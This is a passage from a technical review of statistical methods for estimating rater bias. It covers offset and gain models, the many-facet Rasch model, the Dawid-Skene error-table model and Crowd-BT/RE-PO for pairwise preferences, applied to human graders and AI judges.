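Adding a constant c to every offset and subtracting it from every quality leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Analysts usually choose one solution by requiring the offsets to sum to zero, which here shifts the true offsets of 0, 0, 0 and −2 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The prior on quality doesn't identify the true offsets either, because its mean μ can shift with the qualities. Fixing μ in advance would determine c, but it would require assuming the average quality, which the ratings were supposed to measure.

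We can therefore identify the difference between two raters' offsets, but not the offset of either one. If A, B and C each scored 2 points too low and D were accurate, the estimated offsets would be −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +1.5, so D would look the most biased despite being the only accurate rater.

### Raters who use only the middle of the scale

Some raters avoid high and low scores. Suppose one scores the same four items as 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The first score is 1.5 points too high and the last is 1.5 too low. The errors average zero, so the additive model finds nothing wrong. A gain a_i captures the pattern:

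s_ij = b_i + a_i q_j + ε_ij

This rater has a gain of 0.5 and, with quality measured from zero, an offset of 2.5. In the E-step, the corrected score becomes (s_ij − b_i)/a_i, with precision a_i²/σ_i², so raters whose scores barely respond to quality get little weight. The M-step estimates each rater's offset and gain together by regressing their scores on the estimated qualities. As with the pollution monitors, the regression must use q̂_j² + V_j for the expected square of quality.

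As in the station model, the gain makes the scale arbitrary. Here the zero point is arbitrary too. If the other three raters are accurate and the average gain is set to 1, the estimated gains are 1.14 for each of them and 0.57 for the cautious rater, which is the correct ratio of two to one.

With two unknowns per rater, the raters also need more items in common. According to *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026), M instruments that each have their own gain and offset need at least 2M − 2 links, where a link is one thing that two of them both measured. Four raters would need six links, or seven if the design must still work after losing any one of them. However the raters are divided into two groups, at least two links must connect the groups. These are the minimums for determining the parameters at all, and random error raises the number needed in practice.

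Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fit a gain and an offset to each AI judge in a panel. The judges choose between two responses, but the model uses a numerical input, the log-odds that a judge gives to the first response. They alternately estimate the hidden values and the judge parameters, with penalties that pull gains towards 1 and offsets towards 0. They interpret the hidden value as the panel's consensus, not the truth, which is the correct interpretation for any such model without outside information.

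The method uses the fit to flag doubtful verdicts rather than biased judges. On a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time overall, but only 19.5% of the time on the half of the items whose verdicts the method rated least doubtful.

### Why raters need items in common

If rater A averages 3 on one batch of responses and rater B averages 7 on a different batch, A may be 4 points stricter or A's batch may be 4 points worse. Unless both raters score some of the same responses, the scores fit both explanations equally well.

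MacKay and colleagues give the general rule for the additive model without a prior. If the offsets are constrained to sum to zero, the solution is unique exactly when the links between raters and the items they scored join all the raters and items into one network. If the network falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own arbitrary constant.

Overlap also keeps raters who happen to get the weakest responses from looking too strict. Suppose A accurately scores items of quality 2, 4 and 6, while B is always 1 point low and scores items of quality 6 and 8 as 5 and 7. B is 1 point below A on the item they share, and the additive model correctly gives that difference. The common shortcut of subtracting each rater's own average makes A look 2 points stricter than B, because A's average is 4 and B's is 6, even though A is 1 point more lenient.

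The prior on quality can bring part of this error back. It treats all the items as draws from one distribution, whoever scored them, so the model attributes some of the difference between A's and B's averages to the raters. With a prior variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, EM estimates B's bias as 0.1 points above A's instead of 1 point below. Assigning items to raters at random avoids the problem. If that isn't possible, the analyst can use a much wider prior, or let μ depend on whatever determined who scored what.

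One shared item is enough to identify the difference between two raters, but not to measure it well. With n shared items, the estimate has a variance of about 2σ²/n. If the two raters are linked only through a chain of other raters, the variances of the links add up. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) measures the overall strength of such a network by how easily removing links would split it. In its data on teachers, the estimated effects varied considerably more than the real ones, because estimation error adds to the spread. So when each rater has scored few items, a wide range of estimated offsets doesn't prove that the biases are large.

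MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items out of 100, with assessor offsets having a standard deviation of 15. With two assessors per item, simple averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Simple averaging needed more than six assessors per item to reduce the error to 6 points, while the additive model needed only two or three.

The results on real data were less encouraging. Eleven assessors scored 43 grant proposals, with two assessors for each proposal. The additive model estimated offsets from −20.7 to +14.6 and replaced four of the ten proposals that simple averaging would have funded. Yet a Bayesian comparison of the models slightly favoured simple averaging, and the result depended on the choice of priors. Two scores per proposal were too few to tell whether the correction was an improvement.

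### Peer grading

Online courses provide a larger test. In *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, Piech, Do and colleagues (2013) analysed 63,199 grades that students gave one another in two runs of a Coursera course on human-computer interaction. Each student graded five submissions per assignment, and four classmates graded each student's work. The model assigns each submission a true score and each grader an offset and a reliability, which is the precision of the grader's random error.

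Each student gives so few grades that a simple average residual would be very noisy. Piech and colleagues therefore add a prior that pulls the offsets towards zero. If offsets have variance ω² across the pool and the qualities are known, a rater's estimated offset is their average residual multiplied by n/(n + σ²/ω²). With σ² = 4 and ω² = 1, this factor is 0.56 after five items and 0.96 after a hundred.

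To measure accuracy, they used a few submissions that had about 160 student grades each. They estimated each grader's offset using grades on other work, then predicted each submission's score from four randomly chosen grades.

| Method | Typical error, first run | Typical error, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Offsets only | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Offsets and reliabilities | 5.40 | 4.81 |
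| Best model | 5.30 | 4.73 |

The errors are root mean squares in percentage points. Piech and colleagues credit the offsets with 95% of the improvement over the median. That figure is probably too high, because the median also lacks the prior on true scores, which improves estimates from four grades even when no grader is biased. In simulated data, estimating a separate reliability for each grader helped noticeably only when students graded more than ten assignments. EM and Gibbs sampling, which draws random samples of the hidden values, were equally accurate, but EM took 7 seconds and Gibbs sampling took about 5 minutes.

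Two details limit what we can conclude about persistent bias from this result. Piech and colleagues took the average of the student grades as the true score, even where staff disagreed, so a bias shared by all student graders would not count as an error. Graders' estimated offsets on consecutive assignments also had a correlation of only 0.33. Noise in the estimates would lower that figure, but some of the bias may have lasted for only one assignment.

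*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015), however, found that models of this kind did no better than simple baselines. Unreliable grading caused more error in that course than bias did, so there was less to gain from estimating the offsets.

### Severity on a rating scale

The additive model treats scores as points on a ruler. This works poorly near the ends of a five-point scale, where a lenient rater has no way to give a 6. Educational testing has long used the many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989. It describes the odds of giving one score instead of the score just below it:

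log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = q_j − h_i − δ_d − τ_k

Here h_i is the rater's severity, which is an offset with the sign reversed, δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion such as coherence, and τ_k is the threshold for reaching score k. If an average rater is equally likely to give an item a 3 or a 4, a rater whose severity is 1 unit higher has odds of e^−1, or 0.37, of giving a 4 over a 3, and so picks the 4 about 27% of the time when choosing between those two scores. Adding the same constant to every quality and every severity still leaves the score probabilities unchanged.

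In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to OpenAI's summarisation data, in which 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings on a seven-point scale to news summaries from 19 sources, including several language models and human writers. The model also estimated separate thresholds for each rater, and widely spread thresholds indicate a rater who stays in the middle of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, number 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than the rest.

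Before the adjustment, T5 had the highest average score of any language model, but afterward two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that harsh raters had lowered those two models' scores.

There are reasons to doubt this. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of an article, which should have spread harsh and lenient raters fairly evenly across the sources. The analysis also fitted a separate model to each source because a joint model could not be estimated, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. The evidence that individual raters differ is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking.

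*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out two further limits of standard versions of the model. They usually hold a rater's severity constant across everyone the rater assesses, and common extensions assume that quality is normally distributed. A rater who is strict only with certain responses violates the first assumption.

### How severe AI judges are

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the largest test of severity in AI judges. Twelve judges each scored three times a set of 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the average judge error relative to the human scores ranged from +30 points for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation reflected almost none of the 219-point spread in average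 error.

The average judge was 88 points below the human scores. Without those scores, the sum-to-zero convention would have given Llama an offset of +118, the largest in the panel, although Llama was the second closest of the twelve judges to the human standard. The 219-point range would have stayed the same. The human scores are an imperfect standard, since they came from online marking platforms that did not identify the raters.

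On four sets of English essays, the strictest and most lenient of eleven AI judges differed by 15 to 33% of the score range, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Comparing eleven judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still estimates that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the AI judges as among the human raters.

A constant offset explains only part of the disagreement. In the ENEM data, differences in overall severity made up 16.7% of the variance in scores, and judges' differing reactions to particular essays made up 14.3%. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average error reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Adding a gain to the correction reduced it to 154, but that difference is too small to be sure the gain helped.

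The judges appeared to compress the scale, averaging 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below for the strongest. But sorting essays by an imperfect human score creates such a pattern by itself, because the bottom group includes essays whose human scores were too low by chance. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human rater's scores and measured the judges against a second rater. Compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other, so a gain estimated on one task may not apply to another.

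The judges' relative severity can also depend on the prompt. Rewording the scoring instructions left their order of severity almost unchanged for Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89) but changed it more for English (0.56). An estimated offset therefore applies to a judge with a particular set of instructions, and the analyst needs to estimate it again when the instructions change.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to hate speech ratings and also found that AI raters were consistently on one side of human raters. The human data came from 11,143 people who had rated social media comments on ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human data, then estimated only the AI raters' severities and the thresholds. All nine main models had lower severity than the median person, which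 here means they labelled comments as hateful more readily. Across 33 models, severity correlated with general capability at 0.52, so more capable models tended to label comments as hateful less readily.

Here too, a single severity value per rater was not enough to describe the ratings. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The AI raters were more likely than expected to apply the general label of hate speech, but generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Severity also varied with the group that a comment targeted. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly stricter.

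Unlike studies that find a severity gap, *Judging the Judges* reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity in a Rasch analysis of an English language arts assessment.

Human and AI raters can still disagree about quality after adjusting for severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 open-weight AI judges, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. Both models adjusted for severity, but their quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. Restricting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest judges raised the rank correlation to 0.69.

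The AI panel's quality estimates had a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the human panel. Reliability here measures how precisely a panel's ratings separate better summaries from worse ones by that panel's own standard. Cong and colleagues found that, after the adjustment, the AI judges' ratings fitted worst on consistency, which is whether a summary is faithful to its source, while the human raters' fitted worst on coherence. An offset for each rater can't correct differences that are specific to one criterion.

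## Estimating rater bias from category labels

Raters often give a category instead of a score. A content reviewer marks a response as harmful or safe, and an AI judge marks an answer as correct or incorrect. Offsets and gains don't apply to these labels because they aren't numbers. Bias appears instead as an imbalance between kinds of mistakes. For example, a rater may mark harmful responses as safe much more often than safe responses as harmful.

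### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) devised the standard model for this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their example, several doctors take the same patient's history, their records differ, and nobody knows the true answers.

In the model, each item has one hidden true class. The fraction of items in class k, written π_k, is called the class prior or prevalence. Each rater i has an error table, in which the entry θ_i(k,c) is the probability that the rater gives label c to an item whose true class is k. Each row of the table adds up to 1. The model also assumes that raters err independently once the true class is fixed, so if one rater misses a harmful item, another rater is no more likely to miss it.

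The E-step takes the prior and the error tables as known and applies Bayes' rule to each item. If rater i gave item j the label ℓ_ij, the probability that the item belongs to class k is

q_j(k) = π_k Π_i θ_i(k, ℓ_ij) / Σ_h π_h Π_i θ_i(h, ℓ_ij)

where the products run over the raters who labelled the item and the sum runs over all the classes.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which these probabilities overturn a majority vote. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 the other 80%. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first rater gives the label 1 to 75% of the items that deserve it and to 40% of those that don't. For the second rater the figures are 65% and 30%, and for the third they are 90% and 20%. The two products are

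category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so category 1 has a probability of only 11%. It is rare to begin with, and the two raters who chose it often choose it wrongly.

The M-step counts each rater's labels, weighting each item by its class probabilities:

θ_i(k,c) = Σ q_j(k) over items that rater i labelled c / Σ q_j(k) over all items that rater i labelled

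π_k = average of q_j(k) over all items

Suppose a rater labels five items whose current probabilities of being harmful are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and calls only the first two harmful. The rater's estimated rate of catching harmful items is (0.9 + 0.8)/2.5, or 68%, and the estimated rate of flagging safe ones is (0.1 + 0.2)/2.5, or 12%. Dawid and Skene called EM a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates, but whether it reaches them depends on where it starts.

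### Bias and noise in an error table

Two raters can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Suppose half of all items are harmful. Rater A mislabels 20% of harmful items and 20% of safe ones. Rater B misses 40% of harmful items but never flags a safe one. The table also includes a rater who always gives the wrong answer and one who tosses a coin.

| Rater | Flags harmful items | Flags safe items | Accuracy | Chance of harm after a "harmful" vote | Chance of harm after a "safe" vote |
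|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 29% |
| Always inverts | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If B votes "harmful", the item is certainly harmful. If B votes "safe", there is still a 29% chance that it is harmful, because among 100 harmful and 100 safe items, B labels 40 of the harmful ones and all of the safe ones "safe" (40/140 = 0.29). The rater who always inverts the labels is the least accurate of the four but also the most informative. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, similarly point out that labels from any rater who does worse than chance are useful once the analyst detects the pattern and flips them. The coin tosser's rows are identical, so those votes cancel out of Bayes' rule.

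A simplified version of the model, called the one-coin model, gives each rater only an accuracy. It can't tell A from B.

With three or more classes, the error table also shows which classes a rater confuses. Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, gives the example of a sentiment rater who overuses "negative", giving that label to 70% of negative texts, 60% of neutral ones and 50% of positive ones. This rater is only 1.4 times as likely to vote "negative" on a negative text as on a positive one. The rater labels 30% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones "positive", so a "positive" vote is 3 times as likely on a positive text as on a negative one. The E-step therefore gives the rater's "negative" votes less weight but keeps the rater in the data.

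Symmetric errors can distort the estimated rate of harm more than bias does. If only 5% of items are harmful, A, whose errors are symmetric, flags 23% of all items, while B, who is biased, flags 3%. The error table allows a correction for either rater. The corrected rate is the rater's overall flag rate minus their flag rate for safe items, divided by the difference between their flag rates for harmful and safe items. For A, this gives (0.23 − 0.20)/0.60, which is the true 5%.

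An error table does not show whether a rater would repeat a mistake on the same item. B might miss every threat written in slang, or might miss a random 40% of harmful items through inattention. Both can produce the same table when B labels each item once, but asking B again would help only in the second case.

Passonneau and Carpenter fitted the model to labels from 228 paid crowd workers, who chose the dictionary sense of 45 words in about 1,000 sentences per word, with up to 25 labels per sentence. For the verb "help", some workers overused the first sense in the dictionary, and when one of them chose it, the inferred answer was often the sixth. For 42 of the 45 words, 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 0.99. These probabilities would be too high if the workers tended to make the same errors, because the E-step multiplies up to 25 probabilities as though each worker erred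 independently.

### A score that forgives correctable bias

Companies that buy labels want to know which raters to keep. If they ranked raters by accuracy, they would rate A and B equally and drop the rater who always inverts labels. Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, objected that existing methods did not separate biases that an analyst can reverse from errors that nobody can recover from. They proposed a single score for each rater that penalises only the unrecoverable errors.

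The score replaces each vote with the class probabilities it implies, and then measures how much uncertainty is left. If a vote leaves a probability p of harm and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the remaining cost is 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that two independent draws from those probabilities disagree. The analyst averages this over the rater's votes and compares it with the cost for somebody whose votes carry no information:

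score = 1 − (rater's average remaining cost) / (cost with no information)

In the example with 50% harmful items, the cost with no information is 0.5. Either vote from A leaves a cost of 0.32, so A scores 0.36. B's "harmful" votes leave no cost, and B's "safe" votes, which are 70% of B's total, leave a cost of 0.41. B's average cost is therefore 0.29, and B scores 0.43. The rater who always inverts scores 1, and the coin tosser scores 0. Ipeirotis and colleagues also allow unequal costs, for when missing a harmful item is worse than flagging a safe one.

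B's advantage grows when harm is rare. At 5% prevalence, A's score falls to 0.10 because most of A's "harmful" votes are now false alarms, while B's rises to 0.59. Raykar and Yu propose a score that doesn't change with prevalence and is near 0 for raters who label at random and near 1 for good ones. For two classes, it is the square of the difference between a rater's two flag rates, so A and B both score 0.36.

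Leaving a bias unpenalized in a rater's score makes sense only if someone then corrects for it. A developer who trains a safety classifier directly on B's labels will teach it that 40% of harmful responses are safe, however good B's score is.

### Recovering error tables from votes alone

Votes could plausibly show that B misses 40% of harmful items, even without an answer key, because they provide as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Three raters who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of votes. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent. The model has seven unknowns: the prevalence of harmful items, plus two flag rates for each rater.

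The solution comes from the way raters agree. Let π be the prevalence of harm and let d_i be rater i's flag rate on harmful items minus the flag rate on safe ones. Under the independence assumption, the covariance between the votes of raters i and j is

c_ij = π(1 − π) d_i d_j

With three raters, the other two cancel out:

c_12 c_13 / c_23 = π(1 − π) d_1²

To find π, the analyst also needs the three-way moment, the average product of the three raters' deviations from their own flag rates. It equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) d_1 d_2 d_3.

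This calculation uses A and B from the example and a third rater, C, who labels 90% of harmful items and 90% of safe items correctly. A, B and C flag 50%, 30% and 50% of the items. A and B both flag 24%, so their covariance is 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09. The covariances of A with C and of B with C are both 0.12. All three raters flag 21.6% of items, which makes the three-way moment zero, so π = 0.5. For A, the formula gives 0.25 d² = 0.09 × 0.12/0.12 = 0.09, so d = 0.6. A's flag rate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% on harmful items and 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 20% on safe items. The same steps give 60% and 0% for B.

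This is a stronger result than numerical scores allow, since they reveal only the differences between raters' offsets. If three raters all had B's error table, the model could still estimate that each misses 40% of harmful items. Majority voting would miss 35% of those items, because it needs two of the three raters to flag them. The Dawid-Skene model would treat a single "harmful" vote as conclusive and miss only the 6.4% that all three overlooked. Both figures assume that the raters' misses are independent.

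The calculation also needs three informative raters. If C labels at random, C's covariances with the others are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. With exactly three raters, estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven frequencies, which leaves none for testing the model. Four raters supply 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, so an analyst can check whether the fitted model predicts, for instance, the right number of unanimous votes.

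According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood in 1979 under what conditions the data would determine the error tables. Later researchers proved that the data can determine them for any number of classes, using the same kind of three-way statistics.

### Swapped classes

The votes don't determine the sign of d because the equations give only d², so the values for A, B and C could equally all be negative. In that solution, every item called harmful is really safe, A flags 20% of harmful items and 80% of safe ones, and B flags only safe items. Swapping the classes this way does not change the likelihood. With three classes there are six equivalent solutions, one for each way of assigning the names to the classes.

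Analysts usually choose the solution in which raters do better than chance on average. Gao and Zhou flip the classes if the raters' average estimated accuracy is below one half. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, split the raters into three groups and assume that, in each group, the correct label is on average more likely than any particular wrong one. Both rules allow some raters to be worse than chance. Ba and colleagues fitted the model to AI judges' two-way verdicts and chose the solution that agreed better with the majority vote.

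None of these rules helps if most raters have the classes backwards. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose, the model can't tell which answers are right, though they saw no sign of such raters in their own data.

### Starting values and raters with few labels

EM can get stuck at a local maximum here too, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general. EM also fails if it starts with the two rows of every rater's table identical. No vote then carries any information about an item's class, so the E-step gives every item the same class probabilities and the M-step leaves the rows equal.

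The common remedy is to start EM from the majority vote. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate starting tables from two-way and three-way statistics and prove that, with enough raters and items, EM then gets close to the best possible accuracy. On five crowdsourced datasets, however, the two starts led to error rates within about one percentage point of each other.

Another way is to start from trusted labels. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, counted each annotator's errors on a trusted subset and held the true labels of those items fixed throughout. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to start the model for two AI raters that classified comments in computer code. Two raters' labels alone can't determine the model, because with two classes they supply only three independent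 frequencies for five unknowns, and more classes don't close the gap. The resulting error tables must therefore depend heavily on the human labels and on the prior, which favoured accurate raters.

Treating the best rater's labels as the truth, instead of fitting the model, biases the estimated error rates of the other raters. Walter and Irwig point out this bias in the medical version, where a senior clinician's labels are treated as the truth. If an analyst took B's labels as correct, A would seem to flag 37% of safe items instead of 20%, because many of the items B labels safe are harmful ones that A correctly flagged.

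Error rates are also hard to estimate precisely for raters with few labels. Suppose someone has labelled 200 items, of which 5% are harmful. The estimate of how often this rater misses harmful items depends on ten cases, and if the true rate is 40%, its standard error is about 15 percentage points even when the true classes are known. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can make the squared error of a row in the table shrink faster than in inverse proportion to the number of items of that class the rater has labelled. A seven-point scale treated as seven categories needs 42 separate probabilities per rater.

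Small samples can also produce estimates of exactly 0 or 1. A rater who flagged all three of the harmful items they saw gets an estimated flag rate of 100%, and EM then treats a miss by that rater as impossible. Gao and Zhou note that an estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, so they keep every estimate slightly away from both values. Most analysts add imaginary observations instead. Ba and colleagues add half an observation to each count. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, suggests a prior that for two classes amounts to weights of 5 on the correct label and 1 on the wrong one. Under that prior, the rater who flagged three out of three would have an average estimate of 8/9, or 89%.

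A strong prior on rater accuracy can hide the bias being estimated. *VGGSounder* added 50 imaginary correct labels per class for its in-house experts, so an expert who got five out of ten items in a class wrong would still start with an estimated accuracy of 92%.

*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) addresses the same overfitting by sharing information between raters. Its simplest version uses one error table for all raters, which is stable but useless for finding a biased individual. A hybrid version combines the shared table with individual ones and did well in a range of tests. As with the peer graders' offsets, though, a biased rater with few labels will look much like everyone else under the hybrid.

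### Guessing, thresholds and difficult items

Later models describe how a rater arrives at the label. In one kind, the rater knows the right answer with some probability and otherwise draws from a personal mix of default labels. In this model, A and B both know the answer 60% of the time. When they don't, A picks either label with equal probability and B always says "safe". The mix of default labels is the bias, and the share of items on which the rater uses it is the noise. The model needs only K parameters for K classes, compared with K(K − 1) for a full error table. It also rules out swapped classes, because a rater who guesses can't do worse than chance, but for the same reason it can't represent a rater who has misread the instructions and inverts every label.

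In other models, each rater perceives an item's harmfulness with some noise and flags the item if it seems more harmful than a personal threshold. Suppose harmful and safe items lie 0.84 standard deviations above and below a neutral threshold. A rater who uses the neutral threshold misses 20% of harmful items and flags 20% of safe ones, like A. A rater with equally sharp perception but a threshold half a standard deviation higher misses 37% of harmful items and flags 9% of safe ones. The threshold corresponds to severity in the scoring models. With two classes it adds no parameters, because a rater's sharpness and threshold are another way of writing the two flag rates.

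Item difficulty is a more serious complication. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that a rater is equally likely to miss any harmful item, whether it is a bomb recipe or a veiled threat. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds a difficulty parameter for each item and applies the model to thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists checked for early tooth decay. The dentists agreed little and varied widely in how many X-rays they called positive. Since they all saw the same X-rays, those differences must come from the dentists, but the totals alone don't show which dentist was closest to the truth.

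Item difficulty and rater bias can be hard to tell apart. If most raters overlook veiled threats, either the difficulty of these items or a bias towards "safe" could explain their labels. Passonneau and Carpenter left difficulty out of their model for simplicity, but acknowledged that including it would be more realistic and would widen the uncertainty around each rater's estimated biases. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* adds that it is unclear whether data can determine the parameters of these richer models.

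### Comparisons with majority voting

Most tests of these methods measure how many items get the right label. This is only indirect evidence about bias, but a model with badly wrong error tables should do poorly on such tests. Zhang and colleagues compared the majority vote with a Dawid-Skene model that started from it.

| Task | Raters | Items | Error, majority vote | Error, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
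| Bird species | 39 | 108 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 800 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 762 | 19,033 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 52 | 807 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of search results | 177 | 2,665 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

The model performed better in every comparison, and it more than halved the errors on birds. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), however, found that majority voting beats most models of this type on many real datasets, and that models with individual error tables are most useful when there are few labels per item or the labels are poor.

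Gao and Zhou explain how both results are possible. If 100 of 10,000 raters are always right and the rest toss coins, the majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time, because the coin tosses can outweigh the experts' votes. The Dawid-Skene model identifies the experts and makes almost no errors.

In their other example, the model does worse than majority voting. Half the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, and the other half are the reverse. Because the model judges raters mainly on common items, the first half look accurate and the second half seem to be guessing. The model therefore relies on the first half even on rare items, where they are the ones guessing. With 100 raters, an average of 65 vote correctly on either type, so the majority is almost never wrong. A panel of AI judges could fail in the same way as the model if only some of them recognise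 a rare kind of harm.

The evidence for the Dawid-Skene model is weaker with AI judges than with crowd workers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied it to its panel on four benchmarks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, accuracy fell from 72.0% with majority voting to 70.7%. The paper attributes this drop to the judges' correlated errors. On AlphaNLI, a test of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, and on the other two benchmarks it hardly changed. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, raised MNLI accuracy only to 72.2%.

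## Estimating rater bias from pairwise preferences

When raters compare two responses instead of scoring each one, one kind of persistent bias disappears completely. Suppose rater k adds a constant b_k to the reward of every response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that this rater prefers A to B are

(r_A + b_k) − (r_B + b_k) = r_A − r_B

so lenient and strict raters make the same choices. A rater's offset does no harm to preference pairs, and preference pairs can't reveal it.

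A rater's gain doesn't cancel, but it looks like random error. If a rater perceives only half of every quality gap, a gap of 1 leads them to choose the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%, and a more erratic rater with a normal gain could do the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for a reward model that estimates the average and spread of each response's quality. Adding a constant to all the averages, or multiplying the averages and spreads by the same positive number, leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper fixes the zero point and the scale by also collecting two absolute labels for whether a response exceeds a lower and a higher quality threshold. However, absolute judgments bring leniency back, because a lenient rater will pass more responses.

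A rater's persistent bias remains visible in preference data only if it favours something that differs between the two responses. A rater may favour the longer response, the one with more formatting, the one signed with a certain kind of name, or the one in a certain position, such as on the left.

### One reliability number per rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to raters of uneven quality. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each rater a reliability η_k, which is the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference for a pair. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, rater k prefers A with probability

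η_k p + (1 − η_k)(1 − p)

A rater with η_k = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model. When η_k = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever p is, so the rater's votes don't affect the estimated rewards. A rater with η_k near 0 reverses the true preferences, and the model flips those votes back.

Chen and colleagues maximise the likelihood by alternately updating the rewards and the reliabilities. They suggest starting every η_k at 1, or at each rater's accuracy on a few pairs with known answers if many raters are bad. The starting point matters because the model has the same mirror-image problem as the Dawid-Skene model. Reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every η_k with 1 − η_k leaves the likelihood unchanged. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines a Bayesian version of Bradley-Terry with a quality parameter for each rater, and fits the model by EM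 with simple update formulas.

### How RE-PO estimates reliability during training

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) applies the Crowd-BT idea to training language models. It computes p from the language model itself, using the DPO formula for the reward, instead of estimating a separate reward for each response. It also gives each label a hidden variable that equals 1 if the recorded choice matches the one an error-free rater would have made, and 0 otherwise.

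The E-step calculates the probability that each label is correct. If p_i is the model's current probability for the recorded choice, and rater k made that choice, the probability is

w_i = p_i η_k / [p_i η_k + (1 − p_i)(1 − η_k)]

Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, w_i is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79, so the label is still probably right. If the reliability is 0.6, w_i drops to 0.39. Early in training, when the model gives most pairs a probability near 0.5, w_i is close to the rater's reliability.

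The M-step sets each η_k to the average w_i of that rater's labels. It also trains the language model to minimise

−[w_i log p_i + (1 − w_i) log(1 − p_i)]

so a label with w_i = 0.79 counts 79% as recorded and 21% as reversed. Recalculating every reliability after each training step would be slow, so in practice RE-PO moves η_k a tenth of the way towards the average w_i of the rater's labels in the current batch.

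*RE-PO* includes a convergence theorem. It assumes unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated language model, meaning one whose probabilities match the true distribution of preferences. The model must also give at least some pairs a probability other than 0.5. Repeated updates then take η_k to the rater's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof has two steps:

- At the true reliability, each w_i is the correct probability that the label is right. The average of these probabilities is the true reliability, so the update leaves η_k where it is.
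- The log-likelihood is strictly concave in η_k, so it has only one stationary point, and EM can't settle anywhere else.

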